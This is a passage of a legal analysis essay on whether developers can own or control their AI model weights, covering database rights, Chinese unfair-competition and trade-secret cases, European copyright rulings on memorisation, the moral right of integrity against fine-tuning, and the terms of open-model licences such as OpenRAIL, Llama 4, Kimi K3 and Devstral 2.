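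Because this is a property right, it binds people who have no contract with its owner. If it covered weights, developers could use it to enforce open licences against such people. It would probably cover modified models too. Wolters Kluwer argues that a model fine-tuned by someone else would still reuse the original database if it kept a substantial part of it. The United States has no equivalent right.

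It is less clear whether weights are a database. The directive defines a database as a collection of independent materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. The EU's Court of Justice has explained that materials are independent if they can be separated without affecting their informative or other value. Football fixtures pass this test because a fan can look up one match without needing the rest. Weights may fail it, since a single weight has no informative value without the others.

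Wolters Kluwer relies on a later case in which the court accepted that a topographical map could be a database. The court considered the value of the extracted information to any interested third party, not just to a typical user. On this view, weights might qualify as a database because many people value them, but those people value the whole file. A publisher could extract the cycle paths from a map and sell them separately, but it is hard to imagine anyone buying a single weight.

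The investment must also be of the right kind. In *BHB v William Hill*, a dispute between British racing's governing body and a bookmaker, the Court of Justice held that investment in "obtaining" contents covers spending on finding and collecting existing materials but excludes spending on creating materials. Nearly all spending on training seems to be excluded, because it produces numbers that did not exist before.

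Wolters Kluwer offers several answers. One is that numbers always exist, so training merely collects them. That argument is too broad, since a racing body could say the same of the dates and times in its own lists. A better answer is that the weights represent information that was already in the training data. The legal scholar Matthias Leistner has suggested that structuring raw data might count as investment in presenting a database's contents, and training could be an elaborate form of structuring. However, a recipient cannot normally look up the training data in the weights, so they would be a strange way to present it.

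Only companies and individuals based in the EU qualify for the right. A developer in Paris could try the argument, but it would be of little use to the American and Chinese companies that release many of the most popular open models.

### A copied cartoon filter in Beijing

One developer has won a case over the copying of its model's weights, though not under copyright law. On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users into comic-book characters as they filmed themselves. Douyin had trained the model behind the effect on characters its artists drew by hand and corresponding real-life data. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike launched a similar effect in its app, B612. Douyin sued, asking for more than 5 million yuan and an order for Yiruike to stop.

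Douyin had to show that Yiruike had copied the model rather than just the idea. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court compared the two models and found them nearly identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which process images. It also considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to Douyin's model and whether it had developed its own. The court concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's structure and parameters directly, and counted the lack of contrary evidence against Yiruike, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

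On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a lower court's ruling in Douyin's favour. It protected the model under a general clause, Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and not under copyright law, as National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reported. The developer had commissioned original drawings to train the model, but still did not win copyright protection for it.

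The court reasoned that Douyin had spent heavily on drawings, training and adjustment, and that the resulting model brought it users and income. Yiruike had avoided that expense and then offered a close substitute to many of the same users, which the court considered a breach of accepted business ethics in the AI industry.

Other Chinese courts will probably pay attention to the decision. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court included it in a list of typical cases, which it publishes to make rulings more consistent. Xu (2025), in *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition*, says the case established that the law can protect a model's structure and parameters.

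The result is significant because Douyin did not need a contract with Yiruike. But the court protected Douyin's position in the market, which is narrower than ownership of the weights. If a developer published weights under a licence forbidding political propaganda and a consultancy used them to produce it, the consultancy would not be taking anything the developer had kept to itself or luring away its customers. The harm would fall on voters, and it would be difficult to call this unfair competition of the kind Yiruike practised.

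The Douyin case would be a closer match if a cloud company downloaded a model, ignored the licence's ban on commercial use and sold access in competition with the developer. The company could still point out that the developer had invited anyone to copy the file. A Chinese court might decide that ignoring the licence was unethical, but the Douyin case did not settle that question.

### Other people's songs in the weights

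Courts in Munich and London have also ruled, in copyright cases, on whether a model's weights contain copies of other people's works, but they did not decide whether the developer owns the model.

In the first Munich case, GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI for reproducing song lyrics by nine German writers without a licence. The Munich Regional Court mostly ruled in GEMA's favour in November 2025. The court found that OpenAI's "4" and "4o" models had memorised the lyrics, because their outputs matched the originals too closely for coincidence. It held that lyrics embodied in a model's parameters count as a reproduction even if they exist there only as probability values, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

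On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the court found six musical works in versions of Suno's system on servers in Germany, and held that their presence there was infringement regardless of what music the system produced for users. At the time, OpenAI's case was pending before the Munich Court of Appeals, and Suno could still appeal.

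Some copyright experts dispute the finding of memorisation, according to Pinsent Masons' *Munich court rises to prominence in AI copyright litigation*. They argue that a model stores information in scattered form and assembles it only in response to a prompt, so the model does not actually contain any copyrighted work.

On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, published by The National Archives, an object can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights never contained one.

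The London and Munich rulings, which The Decoder presents as directly contradictory, also dealt with different facts. In London both sides accepted that the weights did not store the photographs, whereas the Munich court found that the lyrics were in the model. An English court might therefore reach a different result if someone proved that a model had memorised a work. The High Court's reading of the law also may not last. In December 2025 a judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025), and the dispute went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

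The judge in the Getty case also said that if the weights had been an infringing copy, Stability would have been liable for distributing them for download, because each download brought a copy into the UK. It would not have been liable in this way for its hosted service, which ran on servers abroad and never gave users a copy. A developer that releases weights may therefore take on more legal risk than one that keeps them, while also giving up more control.

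None of these rulings gives a developer title to its weights. If the Munich court is right, songwriters may have a stronger claim to stop a model's distribution than the company that built it. The usual defence against such lawsuits also does not help a developer claim ownership of the weights. Suno, for example, argued that its weights reflect only mathematically learned patterns, and such patterns would not normally be described as a work of human authorship.

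Still, the Munich reasoning makes the devious approach a little less far-fetched. If memorised lyrics are reproductions, then a poem that a developer wrote and trained its model to memorise is presumably one too. The developer might then claim in Germany that anyone who copied the weights without permission had copied the poem. No court has tested this, and a recipient might be able to remove the poem by further training.

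The EU's Court of Justice could clarify the law in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. But on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His opinion is not binding, but if the judges follow it, the Munich appeal court may have to decide about memorisation without their guidance.

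### What publication does to a trade secret

Trade secret law suits model weights much better than copyright does, as long as the developer keeps them private. A trade secret doesn't require an author or creativity. The information must not be publicly known, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

Two other cases on the Chinese court's 2025 list show how well trade secret law can protect technical data. In one, a New Zealand diagnostics company had developed a procedure for purifying a protein. Specialists already knew the general technique, but the court held that the complete procedure, with its particular reagents and settings, was still secret. By the same logic, a developer could publish its model's architecture and keep the weights as a trade secret.

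The other case involved a maker of industrial compressors. Its competitors had obtained its design software and the numerical data the software relied on, and neither was usable without the other. Weights and inference software similarly depend on each other. The Supreme People's Court ordered two companies and two of their founders to pay about 166 million yuan.

Publishing the weights ends their trade secret protection. Nobody can plausibly call a file secret after hundreds of thousands of people have downloaded it, and a licence that anyone can accept does not keep it secret. The developer may still have secrets in its unpublished training data and methods, but US trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, so recipients can study the weights to work out how the developer made them. Henderson and Lemley report that US courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid this.

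A developer that gives weights to one customer under a duty of confidentiality is in a better position, because the weights can remain secret. If one of the customer's employees leaks them, the developer can sue that employee. In the protein case, a former employee had disclosed parts of the procedure in patent applications, and the court still ordered him and his new company to pay 1.8 million yuan and stop using the procedure. But that order applied to the people responsible for the disclosure. Once leaked weights have spread widely, a developer that sues an innocent stranger for downloading them will struggle to persuade a court that they are still secret.

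## Could a right of integrity protect a model against fine-tuning?

The right of integrity concerns alteration, which includes fine-tuning, whereas copyright and trade secret law mostly protect a developer against copying. To use the right against someone who retrained its model, a developer would generally have to show that the weights are a protected work, that the developer is their author, that the retraining modified the work, and that the change harmed the developer's honour or reputation. No developer seems to have tried this in court. The closest precedents are two Japanese video game disputes in which someone changed the numbers the main program used but not the program itself.

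### Changing a game's numbers

In Konami's game Tokimeki Memorial, the player is a high-school student who spends three years improving himself in the hope that a classmate will confess her love on graduation day. Nine visible numbers track qualities such as science, appearance and stress, and three hidden ones track what the girl thinks of him. Each choice raises some numbers and lowers others, so no player can excel at everything. An importer sold 522 memory cards containing its own values for these numbers. Most of the settings on each card gave the student extraordinary abilities soon after he entered the school. The others started the game just before graduation and guaranteed the confession.

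Konami sued the memory card's importer for infringing its right of integrity, and won. The Supreme Court of Japan reasoned in *Judgment on a case where use of a memory card was held* (2001) that the numbers expressed the main character's personality, so replacing them changed him and took the story beyond its planned scope. Players made the changes, but the court held the importer liable because the card had no other purpose and the importer expected buyers to use it.

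This decision could help a developer, because fine-tuning also replaces numbers and leaves the surrounding software unchanged. The ruling on the importer might even apply to someone who publishes an adapter, a small file of changes to a model's weights, if its only purpose is to remove the model's refusals. *japanese copyright law on users* (2013), a blog post, contrasts Konami's victory with a 1992 US case about a similar device, in which the court held that a player who temporarily altered a game had not created a derivative work.

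Koei, the game's maker, lost the other Japanese case. Its strategy game about ancient China let players create characters with six abilities, each scored from 1 to 100. A publisher sold a guidebook with a disc that let players give these characters scores above 100. Koei argued that the limit kept the game balanced and that the disc therefore damaged the work.

The Tokyo High Court disagreed, in a decision SOFTIC translated as *Koei, Ltd. vs Gijutsu Hyoronsha, Ltd* (1999). It held that the file of scores was not itself a program, though it accepted that feeding in numbers might sometimes modify the program that used them. Koei's larger problem was that the game could develop in so many ways that the court could not identify any definite content the disc had changed. Koei's manual told players to make their own story, and the game accepted scores above 100 from other tools without checking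 them.

A general-purpose model is more like Koei's game than Konami's, because it has no planned story and its developer often advertises how easily people can adapt it. Its refusals are probably the best candidate for definite content, since the developer can list requests that the original was trained to decline. The developer of a children's maths tutor with a fixed character and a narrow subject would have a stronger case. The court treated an author's stated intention as important evidence of which changes are impermissible, so a published list of forbidden changes might help a developer. Weights that accept any further training would count against the developer, much as the unguarded file counted against Koei.

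Konami also had a protected work, and neither argument establishes that a developer has one. The Supreme Court found that the game's images qualified because they expressed thoughts or sentiments creatively. Weights may fail that requirement because training, rather than a person, sets their values.

### Companies and their employees

Even if the weights are a work, the developer must be their author to claim the right. Most developers are companies, but this is not a major obstacle in Japan. CRIC's *Copyright System in Japan* explains that an author is in principle a natural person, but an employer can count as the author of what its employees create. Article 15 of the statute, in CRIC's *Copyright Law of Japan*, makes the employer the author of a program if employees made it on the employer's initiative as part of their duties, unless a contract or work rule provides otherwise. For most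 other works, the employer must also publish under its own name. Konami, a company, could therefore claim compensation for "mental suffering".

By contrast, VARA, the American visual artists' statute, excludes works made for hire, including anything employees create as part of their jobs. In 1995 a US appeals court used this exclusion to reject a claim by sculptors whose work filled the lobby of a commercial building. Hansmann and Santilli call the finding that the sculptures were made for hire arguable, but note that it spared the building's owners the cost of keeping work that a former, insolvent tenant had commissioned. The exclusion would apply much more easily to a model built by salaried engineers.

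Article L113-9 of the French intellectual property code gives an employer the economic rights in software its employees write, but moral rights belong to the author personally. If weights qualified for protection, a developer's engineers might therefore hold the right of integrity. The developer would need their help to enforce it against a stranger who retrained the model, and an engineer who had left on bad terms might object when the developer retrained the model itself.

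### Software gets less protection

French law largely prevents that last problem by giving software authors a weaker right. Under Article L121-7, a software author cannot withdraw the software or oppose an assignee's modification of it, unless the modification is "prejudicial to his honour or reputation" (French Business Law's translation). An agreement can expand the author's rights but cannot reduce them further.

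An assignee here is someone who has acquired the right to adapt or otherwise modify the software. French Business Law's translation of Article L122-6 lists that right among the author's economic rights. Someone who downloads a model under an open licence may not qualify as an assignee. If she doesn't, she might face the broader French right, under which an author need not prove harm. But a court would probably be reluctant to treat someone with permission to modify a model more harshly than someone who bought the rights.

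In the UK, section 81 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* excludes both computer programs and computer-generated works (those with no human author) from the right of integrity. A developer therefore cannot avoid this exclusion by arguing that its weights are something a computer produced during training rather than a program.

The best authority for treating weights as software comes from patent law. The point is open to question because a weights file looks more like a table of data than like anything a programmer writes. In February 2026, the UK Supreme Court held in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) that a neural network is a program for a computer, because the network, including its weights, is a set of instructions for manipulating data to produce a desired result. According to IPPT's summary, *Artificial Neural Networks are “programs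 for computers”* (2026), this is true even if the weights are frozen, and there is no legal reason to distinguish instructions that a computer created from those that a person wrote.

The court was interpreting the European Patent Convention, and a copyright court could define "program" differently. Still, the decision creates a conflict for a British developer. Likening its weights to compiled programs supports its claim to copyright but undermines its claim to the right of integrity, which does not cover computer programs.

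| Country | Does the right cover software? | Main obstacles for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, in a weaker form | It may have to prove harm to honour or reputation, and its employees may hold the right |
| United Kingdom | No | The statute excludes programs and works with no human author |
| United States | No | VARA covers only visual art, and excludes works made for hire |
| Japan | Yes | Weights may not be a work, and the statute permits some changes to programs |

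Japanese law looks the most promising. Article 20 forbids changes "contrary to the author's intention", and the author doesn't need to prove harm. But it permits changes that a program needs to run on a particular computer, or to run more effectively. This exception would presumably cover hobbyists who convert models for different chips. Someone who removed a model's refusals might also argue that it now works more effectively. The Koei court did not have to decide how far the exception goes.

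### One model, two names

Suppose a company releases a chatbot model called Wren, known for its polite replies. A stranger fine-tunes it to write racist abuse and posts the result online, still called Wren. After complaints, he reposts the same file under the name Gutter.

The version called Wren comes closest to supporting a claim, because people who receive abuse from "Wren" will tend to blame its developer. That blame matters most where the author has to prove harm, and British cases about ordinary works suggest that courts require good evidence. DDG's *Moral privileges* (2017), an article by Jean-Michel Bruguière, describes two claims that failed. In 1996 the cartoonist Bill Tidy complained that a museum had shrunk and coloured his black and white dinosaurs for a book, but he had no evidence that this changed how the public saw them. In 2003 a musician objected to a rap version of his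 track whose words could be heard as an invitation to lynching. The judge noted that the original already belonged to that musical world, and found no proof that the new version had harmed the musician's reputation.

Wren's developer could probably do better than either of them. It could present angry messages from users, press reports blaming it, and perhaps evidence of customer cancellations. If French courts accepted that weights were software with a human author, Article L121-7 would still allow this kind of objection.

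Under its new name, Gutter does just as much harm to the people it abuses but much less to the developer, because most of those people will never learn that it began as Wren. If the download page names Wren as the original model, readers will also see that somebody else retrained it. The new name might matter less in Japan, where the author only has to show that the change was contrary to its intention.

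Trademark law gives the developer a simpler remedy for the first version. The developer needs to prove only that the public is being misled about where the abusive model came from, not that anyone wrote the weights. Monty Python's case against ABC succeeded partly on this basis. But Hansmann and Santilli warn that trademark law may not help an artist whose name the owner has removed from the altered work. Wren's developer could force the stranger to change the name, but he has already done that. The right of integrity would therefore be most useful against Gutter, where the developer would find it hardest to prove harm.

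If the stranger had used Wren to write abuse without changing its weights, a British right of integrity would not help even if it covered software, because, as Bruguière explains, the right applies only to changes to a work's internal structure. Italian courts have been more flexible. Hansmann and Santilli describe a singer known for his environmentalism who stopped a company from selling his cassettes together with a polluting detergent, although nobody had altered the songs. A right that broad would start to resemble a use restriction.

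### Designing a similar right for weights

A legislature could create a new right for developers, modelled on the artist's right of integrity, but Congress is unlikely to be the first to do so. Bambauer and Woods (2026), in *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, argue that even bills to protect artists from AI imitations of their voice and style are almost certain to fail, because American intellectual property law is so deeply hostile to moral rights. AI companies would probably get no more support than artists.

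The idea is still worth testing against the conditions that usually justify a servitude on a movable thing: breaching the restriction would seriously harm whoever benefits from it, later owners can easily learn of it, and it can easily be released.

Developers have something like an artist's reputation to lose. Hansmann and Santilli suggest that the right of integrity suits works that sell for more when buyers know who made them, and makers whose reputation rests on their whole output. Alibaba's Qwen family fits this reasonably well, since a good model in the series attracts users to the next. But retraining one copy of Qwen may leave millions of identical copies unchanged, including the one on the developer's own page, whereas when Allegheny County repainted Calder's mobile, the original was gone until somebody restored it. VARA generally leaves reproductions unprotected even for visual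 artists, and every copy of a model is a reproduction.

The people with the most to lose are often strangers to the developer, such as the targets of Gutter's abuse. A right of integrity could still protect them, because an artist who enforces the right also protects collectors who cannot sue for themselves. Hansmann and Santilli argue that damages should therefore include other people's losses, even if this overcompensates the artist, because she would otherwise have too little reason to sue. The same rule might persuade a developer to pursue a renamed model that was doing little harm to the developer's own reputation. However, it would also compensate the developer for injuries to strangers, which would need to be justified.

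It would be easier to give recipients notice of a restriction if the law imposed the same one on all weights, as it does on all paintings. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) finds that people who build on published models currently work with material that varies widely in openness and transparency. Even under a uniform rule, recipients would need to know whose model they had, and the original developer's name can easily get lost when people merge the weights of several models and convert the result into new formats.

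The comparison with art is strained when a model's weights are openly released. Collectors seldom need to alter a painting, but people download open weights largely to change them. Far fewer models would have been built on Qwen if each had required Alibaba's consent. A developer could give general permission for most changes, but a merged model might still need permission from several developers, some of which may have gone out of business.

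A workable right would therefore have to be narrow. It might forbid only the removal of safeguards against a short list of grave harms, with an exception for safety testing. It should probably also require intent, as VARA does when it forbids "intentional" distortion, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. But this would give violators an obvious excuse, since someone who had deliberately stripped a model's refusals could claim that it happened by accident while he was training the model on medical notes.

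Finding violators would be harder still, because a retrained model may never leave its owner's computer, while a repainted mobile hangs in an airport where the artist's friends can see it. If one in a thousand of GLM-5.3's early downloaders removed its safeguards, Z.AI would have about 400 people to find, and it would mostly hear about those who published the result. Kang and colleagues note that lightweight fine-tuning methods and online marketplaces let individuals build and release models easily, and that the marketplaces' policies may have limited effect.

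### What inalienability would add

A developer can usually give up a restriction whenever it likes, perhaps because a large customer insists or a rival offers a similar model with fewer conditions. If the right against removing safeguards were inalienable in the strict French sense, the developer could not make a binding promise to give it up.

A right that the developer could not waive would strengthen its position in negotiations. If a customer demanded a model with no limits on modification, the developer could truthfully reply that it had no power to sell one. Evidence from Britain suggests that rights holders do face pressure to waive their rights. DDG's article reports that British contracts very often include waivers and "reduce the moral right to nothing", although Hansmann and Santilli thought that artists do not routinely give them. A developer that could not waive its restrictions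 might also be more credible when it told governments and the public that they would last.

Customers might choose another developer, perhaps in a country without the rule. A hospital that stayed and paid for permission to modify a model would risk the developer changing its mind after the hospital had come to depend on the modified model. It would be sensible to copy the French bar on withdrawing software, which would at least stop the developer from recalling the model altogether.

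A developer with an inalienable right could also choose not to enforce it. The critic Clement Greenberg reportedly had the paint stripped from several of David Smith's sculptures after Smith died, although Smith had strongly opposed such treatment. Greenberg was a trustee of Smith's estate, and Hansmann and Santilli suspect that even with a suitable law, there might have been nobody both able and willing to sue him. Similarly, a company that wanted a model without restrictions could buy the developer. It would not need a waiver because it would control the only party entitled to sue. Italian law partly addresses this problem for art by letting the government, as well as the heirs, enforce the right after an artist dies.

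Above all, a ban on waivers governs what the developer may agree to, so it has no effect on a stranger who never asked for permission. The stranger who made Gutter could have done so just as easily if the right were inalienable, and the developer would be no more likely to identify him.

### Free licences and rights that authors cannot waive

For years, unwaivable moral rights have been a problem for free licences, which let anyone use, change and share a work. A licence to modify a work is less reliable if the author can later object to the modifications.

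Creative Commons publishes standard licences for creative works. Version 3.0 of its international licence prohibited users from distorting a work in ways that would harm the author's honour or reputation, unless the law or the author allowed it. For countries such as Japan, where any adaptation might count as a violation, the author agreed to waive that condition or not assert it, as far as local law permitted. Version 4.0 replaced the general prohibition with an agreement by the author to waive moral rights or not assert them, as far as possible and only as far as users need to exercise their rights under the licence.

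The words "to the extent possible" matter in France because an author's advance promise not to object may not bind her. The two free licences that developers most often attach to open models, MIT and Apache 2.0, do not mention moral rights. This omission seldom causes trouble for software, since French law already prevents authors from opposing most modifications by holders of the adaptation right, and the UK excludes computer programs from the right of integrity.

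If the right of integrity covered weights and could not be waived, a company that fine-tuned a model published under Apache 2.0 could still face an objection that the licence could not rule out. Free licences for models would be nearly worthless if the right covered every modification. If it covered only the deliberate removal of a few safeguards, most users would never notice it, just as most people who adapted photographs under version 3.0 of the Creative Commons licence had no reason to think about the photographer's honour. Strict advocates of open source would still object to this narrower right.

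## What do AI model licences forbid after release?

Developers write the limits they want into licences because no country clearly gives them a right of integrity over their weights. Some licences forbid a list of harmful uses. Others, including those of the largest open-weight models of 2026, mainly protect the developer's income. Hardly any forbid fine-tuning, but many attach conditions to the fine-tuned model.

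### Where responsible AI licences came from

In the past, researchers often had to choose between releasing a model without restrictions on its use and keeping it to themselves. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 do not limit what people use the software for, and many research teams could not pay lawyers to write other terms.

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues proposed licences that would permit broad use of an AI system but forbid particular uses, in terms that a court could enforce. Each developer would decide what to forbid, based on its own view of how people should reuse the system. Contractor and colleagues presented these licences as a complement to legislation and a way for computer scientists to show that they took responsibility for what they made.

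A developer also knows things about its model that a legislature does not. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, give the example of a translation system whose many mistakes may not matter to someone using it for fun but could be dangerous in a medical document. A general law that drew such distinctions for every model would be difficult to write.

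BigScience, a research collaboration, put the idea into practice in May 2022 with a responsible AI licence (RAIL) for BLOOM, its multilingual language model. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, people kept asking whether BLOOM was open, and some other RAILs allowed only research. The drafters therefore adopted the name OpenRAIL for licences that let people freely reuse and redistribute a model as long as the use restrictions stay attached. In August 2022 BigScience published the BigScience Open RAIL-M licence, a general version that any developer can apply to its own model (BigScience, 2022).

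### One licence, clause by clause

Under paragraph 2 of the licence, anyone may copy, adapt, publish and sublicense the model without charge, and paragraph 5 allows users to fine-tune it. This grant gives the developer control only if the developer holds a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful.

An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Some are fairly specific, such as interpreting medical results, impersonating people without their consent, or helping the police predict who will commit a crime. Others are very broad, such as any use that breaks any applicable law. To enforce the list, the licensor has to find out how someone used the model and show that the use was forbidden. Sometimes it also has to prove intent. For example, spreading false information breaches the licence only if the user meant to harm others.

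The list also covers some fine-tuning, because the licence counts fine-tuning as a use. Training a model for a forbidden purpose is therefore arguably a breach even before the new model produces anything. BigCode, a project that adapted the licence for its programming model StarCoder, gives the example of fine-tuning the model on known malicious code so that it can produce malware automatically. Neither list forbids removing a model's refusals, though. If Wren had come with this licence, the stranger who turned it into Gutter would have breached it by training the model to harass people, but a hobbyist who removed the same refusals out of curiosity would not have.

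Under the pass-on clause in paragraph 4, anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version, must put the same use restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient and supply a copy of the licence. They can choose most other terms. Hosting counts as distribution, so a company that sells a coding assistant built on the model must bind its customers to the restrictions too. The clause also covers distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's output so that it behaves similarly.

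A pass-on clause works only if every distributor cooperates, and it is unclear who can act when one does not. The blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which BigScience publishes a model, a company called OtherCorp improves it, and somebody uses OtherCorp's version to harass the blogger. The blogger could not tell from the licence's text whether the blogger or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether only OtherCorp could. It was also unclear to the blogger whether BigScience could sue OtherCorp for doing nothing.

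The licence has no clause ending a user's permission for breaking its rules, so a user who harasses people loses nothing automatically. Only patent litigation ends any permission: a user who claims in court that the model infringes a patent loses the patent licence. The licensor could argue that the copyright permission was subject to the licence's terms and so never covered harassment, but the licence describes that permission as "irrevocable", which makes the argument harder. The word would also cause difficulty for a developer that had to revoke a licence under California's AI Transparency Act.

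BigCode's version fixes part of this. The *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, drops the word "irrevocable" and makes permission conditional on obeying the list. The licensor therefore has a better argument that a forbidden use infringes copyright as well as breaching the contract, assuming copyright applies. The agreement still has no procedure for ending the licence of someone who misuses the model.

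The most ambitious clause is paragraph 7 of the BigScience licence, which reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Remote restriction needs a connection between the user's copy and the licensor, which an ordinary weights file does not provide. BigCode acknowledges that its model has no built-in mechanism for this, but says the clause could work where customers reach the model through a hosted service, because the host can revoke their access keys. However, a host can do that without the clause. BigCode's own licence keeps the right to restrict use but drops the duty to update.

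### How many models carry a RAIL

McDuff and colleagues analysed the 174,163 model pages on Hugging Face that listed a licence in January 2024. RAILs accounted for 41,700 of them, or 24 percent, up from 1 percent in September 2022. Only Apache was more common, at 38 percent. By downloads, however, RAILs ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

Much of the growth came from a few well-known models and their descendants, especially the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion and posted the result had to keep its use restrictions. Many of the 41,700 licences therefore probably include use restrictions because the pass-on clause required them, not because each developer separately decided they were a good idea.

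The team also compared 77 clauses from seven licences and sorted them into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost every licence covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most covered privacy. Only some covered healthcare or military use. The licence for the Falcon language model listed far fewer restrictions than the OpenRAIL licences.

Stable Diffusion's version of the licence left out two of BigScience's restrictions, according to the RAIL Initiative. One required users to disclose that content was machine-generated, and the other banned impersonating people without their consent. Both are odd omissions for an image generator's licence. The remaining ban on harassment might still cover many fake images of real people, but the impersonation clause, which mentioned deepfakes, would have served victims better.

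McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen responsible AI licences. One said licensing was "not our expertise", and another said people struggle to tell licences apart. The team recommends a standard menu of restrictions, so that developers who choose the same restriction also use the same wording. This would also help people who combine several models, because they will most likely have to obey the strictest restrictions that apply.

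More recent figures suggest that RAILs have become less common relative to permissive licences. The analyst firm RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million Hugging Face models for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026). Almost 70 percent had no licence. Among the rest, Apache was about two and a half times as common as MIT, and OpenRAIL licences came third, so MIT has overtaken OpenRAIL since 2024. More than two-thirds of the licensed models had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which does not approve licences that restrict use. Some of these labels are wrong, though. RedMonk found models under Apache whose creators had trained them with Llama, which Llama's terms did not allow.

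### What the main model families restrict

Meta's Llama 2 licence prohibited a list of harmful uses, banned using the model to improve rival models, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence. The Llama 4 licence, from 2025, keeps the list and the user threshold but lets people train other models on Llama's output. If they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama".

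Meta has since turned to a new model family, Muse. It kept the first model, Muse Spark, closed, and in August 2026 announced a smaller one, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache licence. By early September it had not published Glimmer's weights, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026).

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI is mostly concerned with companies that might resell its work. Its licence for Kimi K3, published with the weights on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page in July 2026, has a special rule for businesses that give customers access to a language model and meaningful control over its inputs or training. Such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The licence counts all revenue, so a supermarket chain that also hosted models would need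 an agreement even if it earned almost nothing from hosting.

K3 also has a naming rule, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both rules. The licence's only limit on harmful use is a duty to obey the law, so it does not forbid fine-tuning K3 to produce racist abuse where such abuse is legal.

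Alibaba licenses its small and large models differently. Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on a consumer's computer, is under an Apache licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that the far larger Qwen3.8-Max has a custom licence with a naming rule like Moonshot's. Hosting services and coding assistants that build on Qwen3.8-Max need a separate licence once their revenue exceeds $50 million a year. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes the small model as a way to attract customers, since businesses that build their tools around it and grow enough to need the large one may have to negotiate with Alibaba or use its cloud service.

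The French company Mistral also releases its models under different licences. Simon Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026), from a software developer's blog, quotes the terms for Devstral 2, a programming model released in December 2025. Mistral called them a modified MIT licence, but the modification denies all rights to any company with global revenue above $20 million a month. Mistral released the smaller version under the Apache licence. Spokes Wiki's *Open-weight models* also lists Mistral Large 3 and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache, and DeepSeek R1 under MIT. Google's earlier Gemma models had a custom licence.

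| Model | Licence | Main commercial limits | Do they cover fine-tuned versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Separate agreement for larger hosting businesses; naming rule for large products | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Separate licence for larger hosting and coding-assistant businesses; naming rule for large products | Apparently, since they cover services built on the model |
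| Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | No use by companies with revenue above $20 million a month | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None | No limits to pass on |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None | No limits to pass on |

### Terms that follow the fine-tuned model

None of these licences forbids fine-tuning in general, but the high-risk version of the Allen Institute for AI's ImpACT licence does, since it does not allow modified versions at all. Most developers want people to build on their models, but limit what can be done with the result.

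Suppose a start-up fine-tunes Devstral 2 to write accounting software, which the licence allows because the start-up is small. A bank with revenue of $500 million a month then wants to use the start-up's version. The licence forbids this because Mistral's revenue limit covers modified versions, whoever provides them. The start-up cannot sell the bank the rights it needs, even though it did most of the work the bank cares about.

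It can be unclear what such a term covers. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, an email to an open-source mailing list, Duan (2025) raised several problems with the naming rule in the licence for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. Duan asked whether the rule applies to a developer's own model if the developer used Kimi only to clean the data for it, what counts as a derivative work, and whose monthly users should be counted, since people may sublicense Kimi.

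The OpenRAIL drafters dealt with some of this by defining modified versions broadly enough to include distilled models. But their licence lets people train a rival model on the output, as long as they pass on the list of banned harmful uses with it. A ban on training rivals mainly protects the developer's business. RedMonk says that many otherwise open licences contain such a ban, and that developers rely on terms of service because it is unclear whether distillation infringes copyright.

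### Permissive licences and OpenMDW

A developer that releases a model under the MIT or Apache licence keeps almost no control over it through the licence. Recipients can fine-tune the model for any purpose and sell the result, as long as they keep the required notices. Under Apache, anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent also loses their patent licence to it.

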